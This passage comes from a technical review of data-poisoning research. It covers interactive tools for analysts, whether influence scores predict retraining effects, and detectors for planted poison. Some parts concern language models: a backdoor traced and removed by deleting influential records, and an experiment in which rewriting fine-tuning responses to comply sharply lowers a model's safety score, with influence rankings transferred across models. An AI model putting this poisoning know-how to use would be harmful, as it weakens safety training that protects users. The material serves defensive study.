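Zhu and colleagues say the two cases rigorously validate that the tool is effective and usable. The cases show that experts can use the views to move from an average to a particular image and form a hypothesis about it. Neither expert retrained a model to check their hypothesis.

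Three specialists, including the two who did the case studies, later gave feedback on the tool. They saw a demonstration, explored the tool, and filled in the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire with ten statements rated from 1 to 5. It measures how easy people find a system to use, so a high score doesn't mean that their conclusions are right. The specialists praised the links between the views, and the one who had studied the cats said that the tool had revealed a pattern nobody had noticed.

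They also asked for more kinds of attack and for adjustable PGD settings. One wanted to see attacked images next to the originals in the scatterplot and boundary diagram, which would help an analyst see where an attack moves an image as well as how close the original is to the boundary.

### A study that measured learning

*Panda or not Panda?* describes AdvEx, a system for students who know some machine learning but little about attacks. The evaluation measured what participants knew before and after using the tool, which makes it more informative than an interview in that respect.

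AdvEx shows how evasion attacks affect image classifiers. Users move a slider to make an attack stronger and watch accuracy fall while images move around a scatterplot. They can click an image to see the original, the added noise, the altered version and the model's confidence in each class. An animation explains the attack step by step. The system can display two models side by side, so a student can see that the same attack harms one more than the other.

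Twelve students first answered nine questions, five on material that AdvEx teaches and four on general knowledge of machine learning. They then had five minutes for a tutorial and up to 30 minutes to explore a fast gradient sign method attack on CIFAR-10 images. This method resembles PGD with a single large step. Afterwards they answered the same nine questions and ten new ones.

The researchers excluded two students who had scored below half on the general questions. The results for the other ten were:

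| Questions | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 85% | 82.5% |
| Material AdvEx teaches | 50% | 93.3% |
| All | 65.6% | 91.1% |

The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p-value of about 0.0005). It also holds when the two excluded students are included, with the average rising from 62.0 to 87.3 percent. The general scores barely changed, which suggests the students learned about attacks in particular and did not just get better at taking quizzes.

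Some features of the design could still have raised scores on the second quiz. Ten of its 15 questions on taught material were new and may have been easier. Scores also improved clearly on the nine repeated questions (p ≈ 0.0002), where a difference in difficulty can't explain the gain. But students had already seen these questions and knew a second quiz was coming, so they could look for the answers while using the tool. They took the second quiz straight afterwards, so the scores don't show how much they would remember a month later.

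The main difficulty is the lack of a comparison group. AdvEx contains a tutorial and written explanations as well as interactive views, so students might have learned as much from the text alone. *Panda or not Panda?* argues that no existing tool was suitable for comparison, because one covers only a small part of what AdvEx does and another concentrates on the network's internal neurons. It also argues that interactive learning is too different from ordinary teaching for a fair comparison. Comparing AdvEx with a version without the interactive views would have avoided both objections.

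Seven experts, six of them with teaching experience, tried the system with two attacks and four models. They thought it would help students. One noticed in the confidence chart that a black-box attack pushed images only just past the decision boundary. Ma and colleagues' collaborator had seen the same weakness in a poisoned digit, and later data might reverse that digit's new prediction.

Another expert found it hard to distinguish images that the model had misclassified before the attack from those it misclassified only because of the attack. An analyst needs this distinction to know what an attacker gained, though a student can learn the general idea without it. Ma and colleagues use stripes to mark records whose classification the attack changed. The AdvEx team suggested using different shapes or an optional filter, but noted that extra symbols would give the user more to keep in mind.

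In *VATRA*, You and Zhao (2025) moved from teaching students to helping practitioners compare models. Adversarial training can make a model more robust but less accurate or less fair, so developers have to decide which losses are acceptable. VATRA lets them compare models on single images, in scatterplots and by overall performance. You and Zhao call it a design probe, a prototype that researchers use to learn what people need from a design. VATRA addresses the choice between finished models, whereas analysts dealing with poisoning must examine the training data.

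### Measuring whether analysts find the right records

The AdvEx quiz is the closest these evaluations come to measuring performance, but understanding an attack is different from finding the records it exploits. A student could explain the fast gradient sign method and still miss 20 planted emails in a training set of 400. Ma et al., Xie et al. and Zhu et al. did not measure how many exploitable records their experts found, how long the search took, or how many harmless records the experts suspected.

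Case studies chosen by a tool's own team cannot fill this gap. A team can explore a dataset for days and publish the most interesting path, and readers do not learn how many other paths revealed nothing useful. In the interviews, the experts saw these successful cases before trying the tools, so they knew which views had been useful and what kind of pattern to look for. An analyst with a new dataset would have no such example.

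Researchers could test whether the views help by giving two groups of analysts the same data and computed scores. One group would work with a sortable table, and the other would also have the scatterplot, feature list and neighbour network. Each analyst would mark records to remove. The researchers would count the planted records each analyst found and the legitimate ones they marked by mistake, then retrain the model to see whether the target's prediction recovered. Both groups would need enough training to use their tools fluently, since the experts in the 2019 interview needed about an hour.

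The result would probably depend on the attack. A single planted record with a large effect of its own should appear near the top of a sorted table, so the views may only add time. Near-identical copies mask one another in the table but may form an obvious group in a network. The Reddit case suggests that views could also help when a single total hides effects in opposite directions.

The test should also include some clean datasets, because people who expect to find poison may see suspicious clusters in ordinary data, particularly in a t-SNE plot. If the analysts with the extra views found more planted emails but also removed many more genuine ones, the filter's owner might be better off with the table.

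## Retraining tests: do influence scores predict the effect of changing the data?

A visual tool can mislead even a skilled analyst if the scores it displays are wrong. Researchers usually check influence scores by changing the data and retraining:

1. Train a model, choose a target record, and compute every training record's influence score for the target's loss.
2. Select some training records, often the ones with the largest scores.
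3. Delete one, retrain, and note how much the target's loss changes. Put the record back and repeat with the next.
4. Correlate the predicted changes with the actual ones.

Two common correlation coefficients are Pearson's, which measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which compares only how the two lists rank the items. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 when the lists are unrelated.

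Neither coefficient measures errors of scale. In the three-record regression used earlier, the estimated effect of deleting the third record was six times too small, yet Spearman's correlation between the estimated and true effects is 1 and Pearson's is 0.97. A high correlation supports using the scores to sort a table, but not to predict how much a model will change.

### Why the true effect is hard to measure

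A neural network starts training from random parameters and usually processes the records in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Suppose the target's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and deleting a certain record raises the average loss by 0.005. To measure that effect with a standard error half its size, a researcher would need about 800 runs with the record and 800 without it.

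Most researchers delete the record and train a little longer from the trained parameters, which avoids a new random start. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared this shortcut with retraining from scratch and found similar correlations.

The shortcut can mislead when the original model has not finished learning, because the extra training itself changes the loss. Basu and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, where a single photograph is unlikely to change the model much. For each of two test images, they deleted the 50 most influential training images one at a time, training for two more passes through the data after each deletion. Both correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. They then trained for two more passes without deleting anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and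 rose by 0.066 on the other, changes that could easily hide the effect of a single deletion. Basu and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of deleting a group of records instead.

### From small networks to deep ones

In 2017, Koh and Liang found that influence scores agreed with the results of retraining a small image network with 2,600 parameters. Basu and colleagues described this as one of the few demonstrations that the scores worked in a neural network, so they tested larger networks.

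The first tests used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because networks trained on it are small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer, Spearman's correlation between influence scores and the measured effects of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a form of regularisation, and 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line estimate less accurate.

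They next compared six architectures on the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each one they chose the test image with the highest loss and an image with a median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images. With weight decay, Spearman's correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
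|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates were good in the smallest network and poor in the deepest. But each correlation comes from one test image and 40 deletions, and with only 40 pairs, a value below about 0.31 could easily be chance. The table is therefore better evidence of the broad decline than of differences between neighbouring rows.

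The correlations depend on the test image as much as on the network. Even in the small MNIST network, they ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. They also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues deleted training records from the 30th percentile of the scores instead of the top. Some of this drop is expected, because these records have similar scores and a little noise is enough to reorder them. An analyst can trust the top of a sorted column more than the order of the rows below it.

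Weight decay did not reliably improve the correlation. On CIFAR-10, for the image with the highest loss, it raised LeNet's from 0.09 to 0.69 but lowered ResNet18's from 0.69 to 0.42.

### Was the test at fault?

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing.

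But the two experiments differed in other ways. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for its parameters. When the earlier layers are fixed, the usual classification loss is convex in the last layer's parameters, so this test avoids much of the difficulty that depth creates. They also deleted the training records with the highest loss, which may not be the most influential.

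Epifano and colleagues' results on larger models agree with those of Basu and colleagues. Across ten repeats on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. Epifano and colleagues attribute this to the validation procedure. During the extra training on MNIST, the test loss jumped abruptly, which suggests that the model had left its starting minimum, although the influence formula assumes that it stays there.

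The same correlation can describe very different results. An Iris network and an MNIST network both had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual changes. The points lay close to a line for the Iris network, but many predictions were far off for the MNIST network.

Schioppa and colleagues argue that retraining is the wrong standard for judging influence scores. Their theory describes a drift between training runs, which makes the score's accuracy fall as training continues, even when nothing in the training is random. They conclude that influence scores predict the effect of briefly fine-tuning the existing model on slightly changed data. In their experiments, a few training steps on influential records corrected wrong predictions.

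Whether this argument matters for a spam filter depends on how the owner updates the filter. Influence scores roughly describe what happens when the owner trains the current filter for a few more steps on each week's mail. They may be of little use for predicting how an attacker's emails will affect the next version if the owner instead discards the filter every month and trains a new one from random parameters.

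In their 2025 review, Zhu and Cangelosi still list deep, non-convex networks as an open challenge for influence scores. They attribute the mismatch between the scores and retraining to non-convexity, random initialisation and the training path. They also cite 2022 work in which the scores matched a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes roughly how a trained model would shift if one record's weight changed while the model's other predictions had to stay close to their current values.

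### Which change does the score describe?

Two methods can rank the same records differently because one is inaccurate or because they estimate different quantities. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes. It defines influence by three choices, each of which changes the correct ranking: the behaviour to explain (such as the target's loss), the intervention (such as deleting a record or increasing its weight), and the training process that follows (such as one step or full retraining).

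One test used logistic regression on small images of clothing, where the loss has a single minimum and the effects could be computed accurately. The ranking of records changed depending on whether they were deleted or given more weight, and on how the model was trained. The effect of one gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the effect of reweighting a record slightly and training to the new minimum. A tool that compares gradients and a tool that uses influence functions may therefore show an analyst unrelated lists, even if both calculate correctly.

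With all three choices fixed, the remaining disagreement was approximation error, which grew with the size of the change to the data. Deleting records is a larger change than the tiny reweighting that the influence formula describes.

The measure of behaviour also affected the rankings. In a two-class spam filter with a single score, a target's loss and its spam probability both depend only on that score, so ranking records by their exact effect on either gives the same order. With more classes, different measures can give different orders. A logit is the raw score for one class, and a margin is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. An attack can shrink the margin by raising another class's logit without changing the correct class's logit.

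To measure the practical difference, Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20 percent of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and trained an image network, ResNet-18, on the full set. They ranked the training photographs by how much each harmed the predictions for 5,000 correctly labelled target photographs. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 when all the wrong labels come first and about 0.2 for a random order.

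TracIn scored 0.35 when it measured harm by loss and 0.60 when it measured harm by the correct class's logit. An influence function scored higher with loss (0.54) than with the logit (0.42), and highest with the margin (0.59). Deleting the top tenth of TracIn's list and retraining raised accuracy by 1.06 percentage points when the list was based on loss and by 3.20 when it was based on the logit.

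Language models offer more choices of what to measure, because a response contains many words. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions that included some wrong answers and some explanations that belonged to other questions. Methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 at finding the wrong answers when they measured the effect on the answer, but 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the effect on the explanation. A simple gradient comparison scored 0.60 at finding the mismatched explanations when it used the explanation's loss, and 0.24 when it used the answer's margin.

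A third experiment used retraining to test a ranking of backdoor records. The backdoor initially worked on 80.9 percent of prompts that contained its trigger in the right context. The researchers then deleted the tenth of the training set that TracIn ranked highest for influence on the answer's logit, and retrained the model. The backdoor now worked on about 5 percent of those prompts, and results on clean prompts changed little. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that deleting the selected records together largely removes the behaviour, although it does not show that every deleted record contributed.

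### When many documents teach the same fact

Language models often learn the same fact from many documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) tested how this repetition affects attribution. They invented facts, such as a function that returns the same value for every input, so that the model could not have learned them in earlier training. They then fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on 1 to 50 differently worded documents per fact.

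For each question about a fact, they ranked the training documents by influence and measured recall. If ten documents taught the fact, recall was the share of those ten that appeared in the top ten of the ranking. With 50 invented functions, the results for two of the main methods were:

| Method | Recall with 1 document per fact | Recall with 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, which compares compressed gradients | about 0.9 | below 0.1 |
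| EK-FAC, an influence function with approximate curvature | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The other gradient-based methods all stayed below 0.35. Adding documents that copied the question's wording but described other functions reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25, a standard keyword search method, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name that appeared in both the question and the right documents.

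Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. First, the standard methods average over every word in a document, although only a few words state the fact. Second, the usual loss gives little weight to words that the model already predicts well. If p is the probability of the correct next word, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

The negative log-odds is −log(p/(1 − p)). A word predicted with probability 0.99 has only a hundredth of the gradient it would have under the negative log-odds, even if it is the word that states the fact. The same factor, 1 − p, appeared in the influence score for logistic regression, where it was the probability the model gives to the wrong class.

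Yu and colleagues therefore used the negative log-odds as the loss and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring words. Recall for one gradient method was 0.01 before these changes, with 50 documents per fact and the misleading documents included. Counting only the top words raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

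These recall figures do not measure the effect of deletion. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one may change almost nothing, which is another case of masking. A method that ranks each of these documents low could then be right about their leave-one-out effects but still fail to identify them as the source of the fact.

Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark. They deleted the highest-ranked documents as a group, retrained with eight random seeds, and measured how much the model's factual accuracy fell. With the largest deletions, changing the loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 percent for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30 to 46 percent for EK-FAC. Selecting the top words made little difference here, at most six percentage points in either direction.

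This suggests running a keyword search alongside the influence ranking when looking for repeated poison. The search would work less well if the attacker paraphrased the distinctive words.

### Deleting a record and rewriting it

Some attackers can edit training records as well as add or remove them. For example, a person hired to write sample answers for a chatbot can keep the question and change the answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compared this kind of edit with deleting and reweighting the same records.

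They used four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 fine-tuning examples. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. With 300 such questions as targets, they computed influence scores and selected the 1,600 records predicted to help abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to harm it most. They then deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its responses with stock phrases, and retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order.

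Deleting records or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects and sometimes moved abstention the wrong way. Rewriting the selected responses as refusals raised the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained by 7 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the group, while rewriting random records raised it by at most 5.5 points. The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. The effect of rewriting generally grew when Luo and colleagues changed 3,200 records instead of 1,600, but the effect of deletion showed no consistent trend.

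They repeated the comparison for the refusal of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter model. Before any change, the model had a safety score of 0.841 on HarmBench, a collection of such requests. Higher scores are safer.

| Change to 1,600 records | Supposedly most helpful | Supposedly most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
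| Rewrite responses to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the records that supposedly contributed most to safety lowered the score by 0.016, less than deleting random records did. Rewriting those same records to comply lowered it by 0.425. Testing them only by deletion would therefore have made them seem unimportant.

Rewriting random records lowered the score by 0.21, though, so much of the damage came from the rewriting itself. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random records lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.346, while rewriting selected ones lowered it to 0.334. An attacker who can rewrite 2.5 percent of the data may not need influence scores. The stock phrases were also crude. A reviewer would probably notice "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request" if it replaced many real answers. Luo and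 colleagues add that Infusion, an earlier attack that altered influential records, reliably changed behaviour only in image models.

An attacker could still select records to rewrite without access to the victim model. Luo and colleagues used the ranking from their 1-billion-parameter model to choose records for the other three models, and rewriting those records was generally still much more effective than rewriting random ones.

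#### A record with no deletion effect

The regression example shows why records can rank differently under the two kinds of change. Adding a fourth record, (10, 5), to the original three leaves the slope at 0.5 because the new record lies exactly on the fitted line.

| Record | Change in slope if deleted | Change in slope if its label rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.004 | +0.008 |
| (2, 2) | −0.016 | +0.015 |
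| (5, 2) | +0.024 | +0.038 |
| (10, 5) | 0 | +0.077 |

Deleting the new record has the smallest effect of any deletion, because the model already predicts its label perfectly. Its influence score is zero for the same reason. Relabelling it has the largest effect of any relabelling, because the new label no longer matches the prediction and this record has the most leverage.

The same happens in a spam filter based on logistic regression. Suppose the filter gives a genuine spam email in the training set a spam probability of 0.98. The email's influence score contains the factor 0.02, the probability of the wrong class, so it ranks low in the table. If an attacker relabels the email as legitimate, the factor becomes 0.98 with the opposite sign. The estimated effect of the swap is proportional to 0.02 + 0.98, a sum that is 1 for every record. To first order, then, the effect of flipping a label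 depends on how the email's features align with the target's after adjusting for the rest of the data, and not on how well the filter already classifies the email.

Influence scores can still help an attacker find good records to edit, as they did for Luo and colleagues, because a record needs some alignment with the target to score high. But the scores can miss aligned records that the model already fits well. Luo and colleagues saw a sign of this when they selected records by how strongly the model internally represented the question as unanswerable. Many of these records probably had suitable refusals already, so rewriting them as refusals added little, but rewriting them as compliant answers had about as much effect as rewriting the records chosen by influence.

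A vulnerability table therefore needs a separate column for each kind of change an attacker could make. The relative impact in Ma and colleagues' tool measures deletion, and their attack simulations count insertions, but neither measures relabelling. For logistic regression, a tool could add a relabelling column with almost no extra computation by omitting each training record's wrong-class probability from its influence score. The analyst could then flip the labels of the records at the top of that column, retrain, and check whether the target's prediction changes.

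## Planted-poison experiments: do the scores find the records an attacker used?

Planted-poison experiments test whether a score singles out an attacker's records, whereas retraining tests show whether it predicts the effect of a change. Researchers insert or alter a known set of records, train a model on the mixture, run a detection method, and compare the records it flags with the ones they planted. Many also retrain without the flagged records to see whether the attack still works.

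### Counting hits and false alarms

The two standard measures are again precision, here the share of flagged records that are poison, and recall, the share of the poison that the method flags. Suppose a filter's training set contains 10,000 genuine emails and 50 planted ones, and a detector flags 45 of the planted emails and 200 (2 percent) of the genuine ones. Its recall is 90 percent, but its precision is 45/245, or 18 percent. An analyst would have to read, on average, more than five flagged emails to find each planted one.

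If the attacker had planted 1,000 emails and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 900 planted emails and 200 genuine ones, for a precision of 82 percent. In general:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Here r is the recall, f is the false-alarm rate (the share of clean records that the method flags), and p is the share of all records that are poison. If 0.5 percent of the records are poison and recall is 90 percent, the false-alarm rate must be at most about 0.45 percent for at least half of the flagged records to be poison. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in language models made up far less than 0.5 percent of the training documents.

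Many papers also report ROC-AUC (AUC), here the chance that a random poisoned record scores higher than a random clean one. AUC does not depend on how common poisoned records are, so a method can have a high AUC even if most of the records it flags are clean.

### Wrong labels and trusted records

Early work looked for labelling mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, introduced a method called DUTI, which starts from a few trusted items, records whose labels an expert has verified. If the trained model gets these items wrong, bad training labels may be the cause. DUTI looks for new training labels that minimise this sum:

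loss on the trusted items + loss on the relabelled training set + γ × amount of relabelling

Both losses are computed for the model that training on the new labels would produce. A large γ allows few label changes. DUTI starts with a large γ and keeps halving it until it has flagged as many records as the expert is willing to check.

Zhang and colleagues compared DUTI with two simpler methods. One used influence functions to rank records by how much changing their labels would affect the loss on the trusted items. The other used a nearest-neighbour rule, which in classification flags a record if its label differs from that of the closest trusted item.

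One test used 100 points along a wave. The researchers turned one peak upside down, which gave 24 points wrong labels, and placed three trusted items near one side of it. DUTI flagged points across the whole peak. The other two methods flagged only points near the trusted items and missed half of the errors. Influence scores miss distant errors because labels far from the trusted items have little direct effect on the model's predictions for those items. DUTI also requires the new labels to agree with the retrained model, which can spread a correction to more distant points.

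With 160 trusted items, influence scores did almost as well as DUTI at finding 133 wrong labels among 400 handwritten digits. DUTI did better than both alternatives on the loan application and income datasets.

No attacker chose these errors, and they made up 22 to 33 percent of each training set, so high precision was much easier to reach than it would be in a targeted attack. In the loan and income data, a label counted as wrong if it disagreed with a classifier trained on other people's records, so some labels counted as wrong may have been correct. Zhang and colleagues show that DUTI flags clean records when the model misjudges trusted items for other reasons, such as when the model is too simple or there is no training data near those items. This version of DUTI only changes labels, so it is unsuited to attacks like the one with the competitor's name, where every planted email really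 is spam.

### Records that disagree with their neighbours

Clean-label attacks use correctly labelled records. For example, an attacker can slightly alter a picture of a frog so that people still see a frog, but the network's last hidden layer represents it as similar to a particular picture of a plane. Training on several such pictures shifts the decision boundary so that the model classifies the plane as a frog.

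*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the same layer to find the altered images. The method finds each training record's k nearest neighbours in that layer and drops the record if its label is not the most common among them. The altered frog images lie among plane images, so the method drops them.

The experiments used two attacks on CIFAR-10. A feature collision attack moves each planted image as close as possible to the target, and a convex polytope attack surrounds the target with planted images.

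| Attack | Planted images removed | Clean images removed | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 50 planted at a time | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 14% |
| Convex polytope, 5 planted at a time | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 19% |

The precision figures are estimates. The first assumes the defence searched all 50,000 training images, which would mean losing about 300 clean images for every 50 planted ones. The second training set had only about 500 images. The defence stopped every attack in both tests, and test accuracy in the second was 93.9 percent, against about 94 percent without a defence. Low precision may therefore be acceptable in an automatic filter, but it would burden an analyst who has to look at every flagged image.

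The rule fails when k is too small, because planted records count as votes for one another. If an attacker plants five frogs around a plane and k is 5, four of each frog's five nearest neighbours may be the other planted frogs, so the rule keeps all five. With k at 11, each planted frog has seven plane neighbours and four frog neighbours, so the rule removes it. k should be more than twice the number of planted records, but the defender does not know that number. Peri and colleagues recommend a value between one and two times the size of the largest class. If k is much larger than that, the neighbourhood includes too many records from other classes and the rule drops clean images.

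The defence also became less reliable when the target's class had less than about 70 percent as many images as the others. Duplicating the smaller class's images until the classes were equal in size solved this. Peri and colleagues warn that the method may work less well if records do not cluster by class. Both tests computed the features with a network trained on clean data, which a defender may not have.

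In a control experiment, removing a random 10 percent of the images took out only 47 of the 510 convex polytope images but stopped a third of the attacks. Researchers should therefore compare a successful defence with random removal before crediting it with finding the right records.

### When the score of a poisoned record collapses

Other methods start from a known error caused by an attack. In *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the error is one misclassified test image, which the defender may have found through a user's complaint or a deliberate stress test. The defender then tries to trace the error back to the training records that caused it.

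Li and colleagues found that ranking all training images by their influence on the wrong prediction often failed to find the poison, even with the more advanced methods EK-FAC and TRAK. In one test, 1 percent of the training images were poison, but only 0.8 percent of the images flagged by EK-FAC were, which is slightly worse than picking images at random.

Their solution is to measure how the scores change when the test image changes:

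1. Compute each training record's influence on the affected image with its wrong predicted class.
2. Alter the image with an ordinary transformation, such as a blur, rotation or colour change, and pair it with a random label.
3. Compute the scores again and subtract the old ones.
4. Repeat with other transformations, and flag the records whose scores fall by more than a threshold in nearly all of them.

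If a positive score means that a record supports the wrong prediction, poisoned records start with positive scores that depend on the link between the attacker's pattern and the chosen class. The transformation breaks this link and their scores drop, which Li and colleagues call influence collapse. The scores of most clean records change little or in no consistent direction. Some clean scores also drop sharply under one transformation, so the method requires agreement among several.

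With the usual classification loss, the loss for label b minus the loss for label a equals the logit of a minus the logit of b. Changing only the label therefore gives the record's influence on the gap between the two logits. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* found that influence on a margin identified mislabelled photographs better than influence on the loss. In a two-class spam filter, however, changing the label would multiply every score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged, so any improvement would have to come from transforming the email itself.

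#### Three attacks on three datasets

Li and colleagues tested three attacks. BadNet puts a small patch on images and changes their labels. The frequency trigger also changes labels but spreads a nearly invisible pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack that makes nearly invisible changes. The poison made up 1 percent of CIFAR-10 and 0.25 to 0.7 percent of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. These are averages over three runs:

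| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC precision | EK-FAC recall | Delta-Influence precision | Delta-Influence recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
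| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |

Delta-Influence had higher precision than EK-FAC in every row and higher recall in all but the first, where both found all the poison. But most of the images it flagged were clean. It flagged about 3,800 images to catch all 500 frequency-trigger images in CIFAR-10, while EK-FAC flagged about 17,000, a third of the training set.

Retraining without the images flagged by Delta-Influence left the attack's success rate below 5 percent in all six cases. EK-FAC and a method that clusters the network's internal activations each achieved this in three.

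The researchers used a higher poisoning rate on the third dataset, Imagenette, which contains larger photographs. Plain EK-FAC stopped all three attacks there, but its false alarms reduced accuracy. For BadNet, its precision was 22.1 percent and the retrained model's accuracy was 68.7 percent, compared with 49.0 and 79.7 percent for Delta-Influence. Starting from ten affected test images instead of one raised Delta-Influence's precision to 67.2 percent for BadNet, but only from 25.8 to 28.7 percent for the frequency trigger.

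Both parts of the transformation mattered. On CIFAR-100 with BadNet, changing only the label found 99.1 percent of the poisoned records but had a precision of 3.1 percent. On CIFAR-10 with the frequency trigger, changing only the image raised precision to 28.9 percent but found just 26.4 percent of the poisoned records.

The researchers chose the detection thresholds that worked best on validation data. A defender who does not know which records are poison cannot measure precision or recall, and so may get worse results. The defender could still retrain with several thresholds and check whether the known victim recovers without much loss of accuracy elsewhere.

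#### When finding a fifth of the poison is enough

Delta-Influence found 19.4 percent of the poisoned images that the Witches' Brew attack planted in CIFAR-10, or about 97 of 500. Its AUC was 0.38, so poisoned images tended to rank below clean ones. Yet removing the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to zero. When Li and colleagues instead removed the 80.6 percent of poisoned images that the method had missed, the attack still succeeded every time.

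They conclude that the few images Delta-Influence found were responsible for nearly all of the attack. The comparison suggests this but is uneven, because the first test also removed more than 2,800 clean images that the method had wrongly flagged, while the second removed none. Some of those clean images may also have supported the wrong prediction. A fairer test would remove only the 97 poisoned images. Witches' Brew also targets a single test image, so the success rates of 0 and 100 percent may be based on very few predictions.

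By contrast, the defender had to remove nearly all the poison to stop the frequency trigger. A level of recall that stops one attack can therefore fail to stop another.

The starting point of the search also matters. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of the affected test image, they found only 8.4 percent of the Witches' Brew poison in CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked. The same approach succeeded on CIFAR-100. They attribute the CIFAR-10 failure to the poisoned images having a strong combined effect on the victim but only a weak effect on each other.

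### Influence followed by a check of meaning

With text data, defenders can also check whether a response fits its input. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applies this check to models that summarise documents. The simulated attackers altered summaries in the fine-tuning data to reverse the sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce bias against a social group.

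The defence ranks the training examples by the absolute size of their influence on a set of clean validation documents and keeps the top 20 percent. Automatic checks then search these for problems, such as a negative summary of a positive document. In tests on nine models with 10 percent of the data poisoned, the top 20 percent contained 71 to 86 percent of the poisoned examples. After the checks, reported precision was 86 to 96 percent and recall 84 to 94 percent.

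The paper reports that the defence found 93 percent of the poison in sentiment attacks on the model BART-Large, but only 86 percent of the poison was among the candidates, so the recall figures cannot refer to all the poison. If they refer only to the poison among the candidates, overall recall for these attacks was about 80 percent. By the same reasoning, the lowest figure, for bias attacks on Vicuna-13B, would be about 60 percent.

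The high precision also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. With the BART-Large figures and this reading of recall, if 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the 2,000 candidates include 860 poisoned examples and 1,140 clean ones. The checks flag about 800 of the poisoned examples and 42 of the clean ones, which gives a precision of 95 percent. If only 100 examples were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, the checks would flag about 80 poisoned and 71 clean examples, and precision would fall to 53 percent.

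Thota and Nilizadeh also tested an attacker who spreads the poison equally across examples of high, medium and low influence. Reported recall fell from 90.4 to 73.8 percent and precision from 89.2 to 84.6 percent. They suggest that defenders who have no clean validation data treat low-influence examples as clean, but under this attack some of the poison would end up in the validation set.

The checks test for the same four kinds of damage that the attackers caused. An attack with another aim might pass them all, even if the influence ranking put every poisoned example among the candidates.

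### Tracing harm that nobody planted

Training data can make a model less safe without an attacker. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026) traces this kind of damage by comparing gradients. A training example scores high if learning from it would move the model in a similar direction to learning from harmful responses. Unlike influence functions, the method does not correct for curvature. It also uses only the last four blocks of the network, so the researchers could process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs.

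One method scores training examples by their resemblance to a model's harmful answers. Researchers first tested it on models that had learned to write insecure code and then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data for this behaviour was known, so the test resembles a planted-poison experiment. The researchers scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar secure ones. The scores separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance.

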